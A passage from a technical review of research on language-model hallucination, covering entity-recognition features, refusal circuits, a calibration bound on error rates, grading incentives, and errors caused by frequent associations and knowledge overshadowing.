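This explanation is an interpretation, because Zucchet and colleagues did not trace the circuit on people the model was not trained on. They leave open which people in the training data influence its predictions about unfamiliar ones. If partial matches are responsible, the wrong university the model gives should often be that of someone in the training data with a similar name.

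The explanation does fit another result from Zucchet and colleagues, which is that the models were less confident about people absent from the training data than about people in it. For absent people, the most likely token had a lower probability on average, and the distribution had a higher entropy. The output therefore still contains some information about whether a name is familiar. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more people in the same number of neurons would bring the keys closer together and could shrink this difference in confidence.

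Natural text keeps introducing new names, so pretraining on it can penalise a model for guessing confidently about people it has not seen before. Training on a fixed population can't do this, so large models may be less overconfident about unfamiliar people than these small ones.

### Declining as the default

Developers also train chat models to decline some questions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". When asked the same thing as a question in chat format, it apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

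To trace the difference, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, units that each become active on a recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of a particular person. They mapped how the features influenced one another on each prompt, then changed the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its output changed as the map predicted.

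On the Batkin question, features that respond to chat-format prompts in general activated a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. Declining therefore seems to be this model's default, which has to be suppressed before the model can answer. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

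| Question | Usual response | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
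| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper Karpathy did not write | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

The last two rows concern AI researchers, one less well known than the other. Asked for a paper by Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by other people. Some of the features that were active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it could not recall a paper by him.

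The Karpathy experiment supports this explanation's account of when a model declines to answer, because suppressing recognition eventually made the model refuse again. It does not show why the model chose that particular paper. It is also a single example, and the researchers found their maps satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The third row of the table is a problem for the simplest version of the account. If unfamiliar-name features promote refusal, we might expect activating them on the Jordan question to make the model refuse, but the model did not refuse. The interventions that did work also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

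### Steering recognition

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found similar features in open models, using more examples. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of the subject's attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. A lucky guess could put a subject in the wrong group, but the groups should still differ clearly on average.

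They then used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at the last token of each name into features. For each feature j, they compared how often it was active in the two groups:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A score of 1 would mean a feature was active on every known subject and no unknown one. To find features that worked for all four types of subject, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. The leading unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter model was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

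Each feature corresponds to a direction d in the residual stream, so the researchers could strengthen it by adding a multiple of that direction:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

In a test on 100 questions about unknown subjects, adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction.

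The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual vector, so they could have disturbed the model in unusual ways, although directions for randomly chosen features served as a control. Changing the weights gives stronger evidence that the model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer, because it removes a signal instead of adding an exaggerated one. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

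The same directions also affected recall. In the smaller Gemma, two attention heads that extract attributes, L18H5 and L20H3, normally attended more to known subjects than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the subject reduced this attention even when the subject was well known, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues left open whether weak attention to a subject causes an error or results from something earlier. When Ferrando and colleagues changed only the subject's vector, the attention of later heads changed too. Weak attention can therefore result from what earlier layers have, or have not, added to the subject's vector. In that case, forcing the heads to attend more would not supply the missing fact.

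Recognising a subject is also easier than predicting whether an answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that were active before the model answered and that separated correct answers from errors. They excluded questions the model declined to answer. Their best feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model scored 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The feature was also active on ordinary text about things that were undisclosed or undecided, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

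### Recognition that does not lead to refusal

A model may internally distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and still answer every question. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish chat models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians).

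Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity of each model's MLP neurons was before the model began its answer. The better of two measures separated famous from invented names with scores of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and model. The number of tokens in an athlete's name scored only 0.61 to 0.68, so name length cannot explain the result. The measures separated famous from obscure real names equally well, so they did not depend on something odd about invented names.

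The models' answers hardly reflected this difference. Brzezinka sampled 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and used another language model to classify them. The classifier found two refusals and one hedged answer. The prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but one sentence was enough for a model to write that it did not know the person.

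*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models' answers. When asked about obscure people, some models often responded "unknown", while others always produced a confident-looking biography. The answers alone don't show whether the second group failed to recognise that the names were unfamiliar or recognised this and answered anyway. Brzezinka's measurements favour the second explanation for the Polish models, but they are correlational, so the models may not use the signal that a researcher can read.

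Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that determine whether a model answers. They tested ten newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text from which the necessary information was missing. Just before the model produced its first token, they calculated

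$$\Delta = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t$$

Here z_t is the logit of token t, the set A contains tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know", and C contains all other tokens. If Δ is positive, the model tends to answer. The sign of Δ correctly predicted whether the model answered in 97.6% of cases.

On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive Δ, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. But Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models partly distinguished between the two.

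Nguyen and colleagues gave every head and MLP an adjustable multiplier to locate the components responsible. They trained the multipliers to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all of them open or closed. The components that resisted this push made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention. The researchers conclude that the signal to abstain often comes too late and is too weak to reverse the earlier push towards an answer.

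Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions. It also raised wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. This mostly made the models more cautious overall, rather than better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

A small classifier that took each component's contribution as a separate input chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and reduced wrongful refusals to 12.7%. A similar classifier using random components outside the circuit reached only 69.4%. The circuit's components therefore contain some information about whether a question is answerable that the model loses when it adds their contributions together.

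Removing the components that promote answering changed 31.7% of the decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. This result does not fit a simple account in which one group of components promotes answering and the other opposes it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the components that promote answering also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

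In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, declining appeared to be the default. The results may differ because the models do, but the questions were also different. A question with no definite answer can be about a very familiar subject, and recognising that subject would make the model more likely to answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit may not be the one that fails when a model is asked about an unfamiliar person.

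### When recognition arises

Ferrando and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of when recognition develops. They used the published Gemma Scope autoencoders, whose developers had trained them with ordinary pretraining text on the base version of Gemma 2, before its chat training. The directions Ferrando and colleagues found with these autoencoders still controlled refusals in the chat version. Recognition must therefore have developed during pretraining, and chat training then connected it to refusal. This would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed a sport for Batkin in plain text but declined in chat format.

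In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, a difference in confidence between known and unknown people appeared when the models first learned about individuals. But the experiments measured only the models' output, so they did not establish whether the models had separate features for recognition. Tuomi proposes comparing matched prompts across the published Pythia checkpoints to find when a model begins to make a distinction. Doing this with real and invented names could show whether recognition develops before, with or after the recall of facts.

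### Why a well-calibrated model makes errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation that does not involve circuits. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. Their argument compares producing a true statement with recognising one.

Take a set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones V and errors E. A language model gives each statement x a probability, written p̂(x). It can also serve as a classifier that accepts x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Test this classifier on an equal mixture of statements from the training text and errors drawn at random, and call the share it gets wrong err_iiv (for "Is It Valid"). The probability that the model produces an error then satisfies

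$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

In the proof, one of the classifier's two kinds of mistake is accepting a false statement. It does this only if the model gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of false statements it accepts can't exceed the total probability the model gives them.

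The classifier also wrongly rejects valid statements when the model gives them too little probability. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold are as common in its output as in the training text. Valid statements below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the other statements below the threshold must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the test.

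For example, if a model has no information about someone's birthday, it can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so its classifier does little better than chance. With err_iiv close to one half, the bound on the error rate is close to 1.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, N. Suppose a text states birthdays 100 times, once each for 20 people and eight times each for 10 others. The singleton rate is 20/100, or 0.2, although two thirds of the people are singletons. According to a result associated with Alan Turing, this rate estimates the chance that the next example will be one never seen before, and therefore how often the model will face questions whose answers were absent from its training.

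For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 100 million examples about birthdays, the error rate is at least 0.18, minus δ. With only one million examples, the bound falls to about 0.08. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version without prompts or abstentions in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

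The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it would no longer be calibrated to text that usually gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps the calibration error δ small, because δ equals the rate at which the loss changes when all probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ were large, a simple rescaling would lower the loss. They cite OpenAI's test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. That test had only four possible answers per question, so it is weak evidence about open questions on obscure people.

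The theorem assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, that every training statement is true, and that the right answer to one question reveals nothing about any other. Real facts often have patterns, such as a surname that suggests a native language, and these let a model make fewer errors than the theorem allows for arbitrary facts. False statements in the training text raise the error rate.

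Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors are avoidable, contrary to what critics of language models sometimes claim. They point out that a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise responds "I don't know" makes no errors. Their bound applies to models that closely match the distribution of their training text, and later training can move a model away from it.

A calibrated model can also be wrong without being confident. A model that gives each of 365 dates an equal probability is calibrated, yet it names a wrong date 364 times out of 365. The bound explains why a base model makes false statements about people who did not appear in its training data, but not why it would give one of those statements a probability of 0.9.

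The models of Zucchet and colleagues became overconfident about people absent from their training data, and the theorem doesn't predict this. Each person in the training data appeared about 32 times, so the singleton rate was close to zero by the end of training. The bound therefore allows a model to make almost no errors about the training population, and it doesn't apply to people outside that population. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between training and test data as a separate cause of errors.

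### Grading that rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when its best answer has a low probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from training models this way, because a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

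They propose that each question state a confidence target t and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability of being correct, is greater than the target t. The penalty on AA-Omniscience corresponds to a target of 0.5. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Stating the target in the question matters because the best balance between answering and abstaining depends on it.

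The mathematics of the incentive is simple and hard to dispute, but the incentive's effect on real models is less certain. Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different grading rules to measure how much the rules change guessing. Nguyen and colleagues also found that their models declined 32% of the questions they should have answered, which a model that had learned only to guess would not do. Those models seem to be poor at deciding when to abstain, as well as too willing to answer in some cases.

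### Familiar names and missing facts

The statistical account explains why a model lacks a good answer and why pretraining favours answering anyway. The circuit account describes what happens inside a model that has also learned to decline. Both accounts apply when a model recognises a person but lacks the particular fact.

The theorem concerns how often the answer to a particular question appears in the training data, not how often the person is mentioned. The data might name a scientist 10,000 times but give the scientist's birthday only once. That birthday is then as rare in the data as an obscure person's, but the name is familiar. If a familiar name switches off the model's tendency to decline, as it seems to in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model will answer even though it has little basis for doing so.

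Brzezinka's results fit this combination. Even the smallest Polish model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly internally, yet it got 0 of the 42 questions about famous athletes right in all five attempts, while the largest got 19. A more lenient standard, which tolerated omissions and cut-off answers, raised these numbers to 6 and 33. Most of the small models' failures under the strict standard occurred because they identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements.

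A training experiment could separate familiarity with a person's name from familiarity with a particular fact about them. Researchers could train a model on biographies in which some people appear often but one of their attributes appears only once, then compare its errors on that attribute with its errors about people who appear rarely. If recognition depends mainly on the name, the model should decline less often, and perhaps guess more confidently, for the common people, even though it has seen the tested attribute equally rarely for both groups.

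## When a frequent association beats the right fact

A model can choose the wrong answer to a question even when it correctly states the deciding facts if asked for them directly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for such errors in models from four companies. They suggest that a question can activate several stored associations, and that the model errs when one that was frequent in training overrides the one the question requires.

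### Choosing between two scientists

Hu and colleagues picked pairs of scientists with very similar Wikipedia-based profiles and had Google's Gemini write a description for each pair. Each description fit both scientists except for one detail, which ruled out one of them. The researchers gave the model being tested both names and the description, without web search, and asked it to choose the matching scientist. They also asked two questions, in separate prompts, to check whether it got the deciding fact right for each scientist.

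The table gives the share of wrong choices on 2,925 questions:

| Model | Reasoning | All questions | Both facts known | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
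| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37.2% |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Knowing both facts helped most models a lot but barely helped DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. More reasoning greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek but changed little for the other two models.

Depending on the model and setting, between 36% and 80% of the errors were on questions for which the model had learned both facts. The highest figure is for Gemini, which had learned both facts for 98% of the questions and so had few chances to make other errors. Gemini also wrote the questions, so its low error rates are hard to compare with those of the other models.

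When the researchers put both full profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore compare two scientists when the prompt contained the facts. They failed when they had to retrieve the deciding fact from their weights while the description also suggested other associations.

### How frequency can outweigh the question

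Hu and colleagues describe an answer as the result of two hidden steps. The model first picks out a cue k in the prompt (they call it a key, but it has nothing to do with the keys of attention heads or MLPs). It then retrieves an association t for that cue and answers accordingly. With w for the wrong answer, r for the right one and z for the prompt, they derive

$$\frac{P(y_w \mid z)}{P(y_r \mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi(k_w, t_w)}{\pi(k_r, t_r)} \cdot \frac{P(y_w \mid z; k_w, t_w)}{P(y_r \mid z; k_r, t_r)}$$

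Here π is the share of the training text in which a cue and an association occur together. The second fraction compares how reliably each association leads to its own answer.

In one example, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. This rules out Einstein, but text about special relativity is overwhelmingly about him, so mentioning it may cause the model to retrieve Einstein despite the "not".

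The formula assumes that the prompt narrows the choice to two associations and then favours neither. Taken literally, this would make a model follow the more frequent association every time, yet all the models in the table chose correctly more often than not. Hu and colleagues say that the assumption suits cues that rarely appeared together in training. They add that frequency can still win when the prompt does favour the right answer, if the difference in frequency is large enough. In a follow-up study, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, include the evidence from the question x explicitly:

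$$\frac{P(y_w \mid z, x)}{P(y_r \mid z, x)} \propto \frac{\pi(k_w)}{\pi(k_r)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid k_w)}{P(x \mid k_r)}$$

In an invented example, the association that leads to Einstein was 10 times as frequent in training as the one that leads to Fermi, but the wording of the question fits the Fermi association 4 times as well. If we treat the two sides of the formula as equal, the odds are 10 × 1/4, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of Einstein. If these are the only two possible answers, the model gives Einstein, the wrong one, a probability of 0.71. If the wording fit the Fermi association 20 times as well, that probability would fall to 0.33.

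Hu and colleagues could not measure the frequencies in their formula because they had no access to the models' training data. They instead tested a simpler idea, that models are biased toward famous names. They estimated fame from the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. In all eight settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. One possible reason is that a model has learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily.

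The researchers conclude that the errors depend on how often a person appears with a particular award, institution or field. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not count such pairings, so the experiment doesn't show that frequency caused the errors.

They also wrote 500 everyday questions that require no knowledge of individuals. A typical one is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because the training text usually associates short distances with walking. Error rates across the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Frequent associations may therefore mislead models in general, but these results are weak evidence about factual recall because the prompt already contains the decisive information.

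### Removing one phrase from the question

Tong and colleagues looked for the cue behind individual wrong answers. In their opening example, a model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, is associated with Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chooses Clapton. Both musicians are associated with the record label, but Tong and colleagues suggest that the model associates it more strongly with Clapton.

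To test such explanations, they used the scientist questions and Llama 3.1 8B, and kept only questions for which the model knew both facts. They measured the model's preference for the wrong name as

$$m = \ell(y_w) - \ell(y_r)$$

where ℓ is the average log probability per token of a name. They then neutralised one keyword, such as an award or a university, by replacing its token vectors with the average vector of the vocabulary. The effect of the keyword is the resulting change in m. If m falls from 0.5 to −0.1, for example, the keyword had an effect of 0.6 in favour of the wrong name, and the model now prefers the right one.

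The average size of the effect was 0.453 on 454 questions that the model answered wrongly and 0.500 on 612 that it answered correctly. For other phrases of the same length, the figures were 0.037 and 0.000. A single keyword can therefore have a large influence. This influence is no greater in wrong answers than in right ones, so strong associations alone do not cause errors.

The comparison with other phrases is less clear than it looks in these averages, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. A phrase could have large effects on individual questions and still have an average effect of zero.

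Tong and colleagues also asked the model to describe each scientist freely. For the questions it had answered wrongly, it mentioned a keyword in 41% of its descriptions of the scientist whose profile contained it, and in 8% of its descriptions of the other scientist. The figures were almost the same for the questions it had answered correctly. They take this as evidence that the model ties keywords to particular people. However, they had selected keywords that distinguish the two profiles, so part of the difference is correct knowledge.

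Right and wrong answers differed more in how the keywords combined. Tong and colleagues called two keywords opposed if one favoured the right name and the other favoured the wrong name, each with an effect above 0.10. On average, 19.3% of the keyword pairs in a question were opposed when the model answered wrongly, and 13.7% when it answered correctly. The difference is statistically reliable but too modest to identify most wrong answers.

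A further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers took 91 wrongly answered questions with an opposed pair, neutralised one or both keywords and sampled ten new answers each time:

| Neutralised | Right name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| Keyword favouring the wrong name | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| Keyword favouring the right name | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both keywords | 25.9% | 70.5% |
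| Random phrase, matched to the first keyword | 38.0% | 60.1% |

Neutralising the misleading keyword raised the share of right answers by 14.5 percentage points, while neutralising a random phrase instead had almost no effect. This is causal evidence that the keyword contributed to the errors. The questions were chosen because two keywords had strong, opposing effects on the answer, so the gain on a typical error is probably smaller. The model named the right scientist in 38% of samples before any change, so it was not very confident in many of its wrong answers.

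Such errors may be less common on ordinary questions. Tong and colleagues sorted errors by asking the model about the relevant facts separately and repeating each question. They attributed 57% of the errors on the scientist questions with known facts to distraction by the prompt, but only 11% of the errors on trivia questions. They attributed most of the other trivia errors to the model having learned something false (48%) or lacking the fact (37%). These shares are rough because the sorting rules differed between datasets.

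### Changing how often a model sees an association

To test whether frequency causes the preference, Tong and colleagues trained models on 50 pairs of fictional people. Each person appeared in 40 sentences. One institution appeared in 2 of those sentences in every run, and a second appeared in 2 to 28, depending on the run. The remaining sentences contained neutral facts. The two institutions swapped roles for the other person in the pair.

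The test prompt contained biographies of both people, and both mentioned the same institution, so the institution gave no logical reason to prefer either person. The researchers measured how much the model's preference for the wrong person changed when they replaced the institution linked more often to the right person in training with the one linked more often to the wrong person.

| Model | Equal exposure | Largest difference in exposure | Slope |
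|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope is the fitted change in preference from equal exposure to the largest difference in exposure. It was positive in all nine runs, three for each model. Since only the training frequencies changed, this is causal evidence that training a model on an association more often increases its preference for that association. The size of the effect varies tenfold. At the largest difference in exposure, the effect multiplies the relative probability of the wrong name by about 1.76 per token in Ministral but only by 1.07 in Llama.

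The researchers started from already trained models and trained only the last four transformer layers and the final normalisation. The early and middle layers, where subject enrichment happens, stayed unchanged, so the new associations must have formed in the late layers. The result may therefore not carry over to associations that form throughout a network during pretraining. They also report preferences rather than how often the answer changed.

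### Knowledge overshadowing

A related idea is knowledge overshadowing, a term introduced by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A question often sets several conditions, and overshadowing means that the model answers as if one of them were missing. If A is the dominant condition and B the neglected one,

$$P(y \mid A, B) \approx P(y \mid A)$$

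When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the model's training text and none of female ones. The model may therefore have learned few facts about female AI scientists, which makes this a weak example of a frequent association overriding a known fact.

For a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements with similar wording, in which one answer was 10 to 100 times as common as another. They then measured the relative hallucination rate:

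$$R = \frac{P(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare prompt})}{P(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common prompt})}$$

Dividing by the second probability corrects for how well the model learned the common answer. On questions about where an event took place, R rose from 51% to 74% in Llama-2-7B and from 30% to 60% in Pythia-410M as the ratio increased from 10:1 to 100:1.

Much the same team proposed a general rule the following year. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, the rate grows with the logarithm of three quantities:

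$$R = \alpha \ln\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R = \beta \ln\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R = \gamma \ln\frac{S}{S_c}$$

P is the ratio of common to rare statements, S is the number of parameters, and L is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that makes it different. The other symbols are fitted constants, and each formula holds when the other two quantities are fixed. If doubling P from 10 to 20 adds 8 percentage points to R, doubling it again to 40 should add another 8.

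The researchers fitted these lines to models trained from scratch on random token sequences, then used them to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average. This is a real test on new data, although the same team ran it with the same kind of artificial imbalance.

A straight line cannot hold for every ratio, because the rate cannot exceed 100%. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had already reached that limit at a ratio of 100 to 1. The effect of model size was also irregular at that ratio. The rate was 95.8% for the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, and 92.7% for the largest, with 2.8 billion.

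The law also has no term for the length of training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar datasets and measured the rate after every pass through the data. It often rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. In larger models and at higher ratios, it tended to rise earlier but also to fall more quickly. The law predicts more overshadowing as either model size or the ratio increases, so it can hold only at certain stages of training.

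Huang and colleagues attribute the recovery to changes in what makes up the training loss. At first, the common statements account for most of the loss, so the model mainly improves on those. Once it has learned them, the rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's errors on them. This resembles the plateau in the biography experiments, where models learned frequent patterns before facts about individuals.

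On this view, overshadowing is an unfinished stage of learning. A model trained repeatedly on the same small dataset can get past this stage, but a model in ordinary pretraining may see a rare fact too few times to do so. It would then give a wrong answer because it had barely learned the fact. Hu and colleagues used separate questions to check for this, but the other two teams did not.

There is some evidence that models do learn part of an overshadowed fact. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way of choosing answers that compares the full prompt X with a version X' from which they had masked the neglected words. In its basic form, it scores each candidate by

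$$s(y) = \ln P(y \mid X) - \ln P(y \mid X')$$

Suppose a question asks for a famous singer in North Korea, and the model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 0.50 and an actual singer 0.10. Without the word "singer", the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.02. The scores are then −0.18 and 1.61, so the method chooses the singer. On the researchers' synthetic test, it raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 20.8% to 46.8%. In the cases it corrected, the neglected words must have influenced the model's probabilities, but too weakly to determine the answer.

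### A stored fact against a statement in the prompt

None of the experiments by Hu, Tong or Zhang and their colleagues identifies the attention heads that determine which of two answers a model gives. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does identify such heads, but for a different conflict, between a fact recalled from the model's weights and a word copied from the prompt. Each prompt given to GPT-2 small stated something false and then repeated the sentence without its ending, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the copied word (here "Google") to the recalled one ("Apple") in 96% of cases.

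Several heads in layers 7 to 10 raised the score of "Google". Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution against it. These two heads also attended to "Google" in the prompt, and they helped "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google" rather than by supplying the stored fact.

Interventions show that these heads influence how often the model answers factually. Ablating both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention from the last position to "Google" by 5 raised it from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

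In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) confirmed the main results in both models but found that the results depend on the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that the models knew, but GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. More than half of the prompts concerned cars or computers, and many of the product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other subject areas, the false statement still usually won after the change in attention.

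The prompt's wording influenced the answer as much as the heads did. When the second sentence became a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer in about half the cases without any change to its attention. Boosting the two heads as well almost eliminated the copied answer, but the model then gave neither answer in more than 1,300 of 4,329 cases. We would expect this if the heads suppress the copied word without supplying the right one.

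In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues did not find a small set of heads with similar control. Switching off the strongest copying head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Control may be spread over more heads in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

### Two stored associations

Ortu and colleagues studied a competition between a stored fact and an answer written in the prompt. A head can attend to the written answer, "Google", and lower its score. This can't happen when two stored facts compete. If a model completes "The official language of France is" with "Italian", a head that suppresses copied words has no "Italian" in the prompt to attend to. Both "French" and "Italian" have to come from the weights, and in the additive account the same heads and MLPs may raise the scores of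 both.

The scientist questions fall between the two cases because the prompt contains both names but not the facts needed to choose between them. Attention heads that suppress copied words could lower both names' scores without helping the model choose the right one.

Huang and colleagues come closest to tracing competition between two stored associations to attention heads. They used a method like EAP-IG to find circuits that distinguish the rare prompt from the common one. Heads that attended strongly to the distinguishing token appeared in these circuits as overshadowing declined during training, and some disappeared when it increased. In one model, the rare answer overtook the common one at layer 5, where head a5.h1 attended strongly to the distinguishing token and passed information to the next MLP.

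This evidence is correlational, because it rests on attention patterns and the logit lens. Huang and colleagues do not report ablating a5.h1 to see whether the common answer returns. In a few examples, they showed that a pruned circuit gave the right answer where the full model gave the wrong one, but they had chosen the number of edges for each prompt to favour the answer they had identified as right. With enough circuits to choose from, one may give that answer even if it does not reflect how the full model works.

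The evidence is even thinner for real facts that a model learned in ordinary pretraining. Yao and colleagues link a wrong answer in their Malaysia case to a particular mover head, but this is one example without an ablation. Researchers could use the scientist questions for a better test in an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B, since Tong and colleagues have already identified questions where one keyword misleads it. They could neutralise that keyword, copy each head's output from the new run into the original run, and see which heads restore the right name.

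## What later training does to recall

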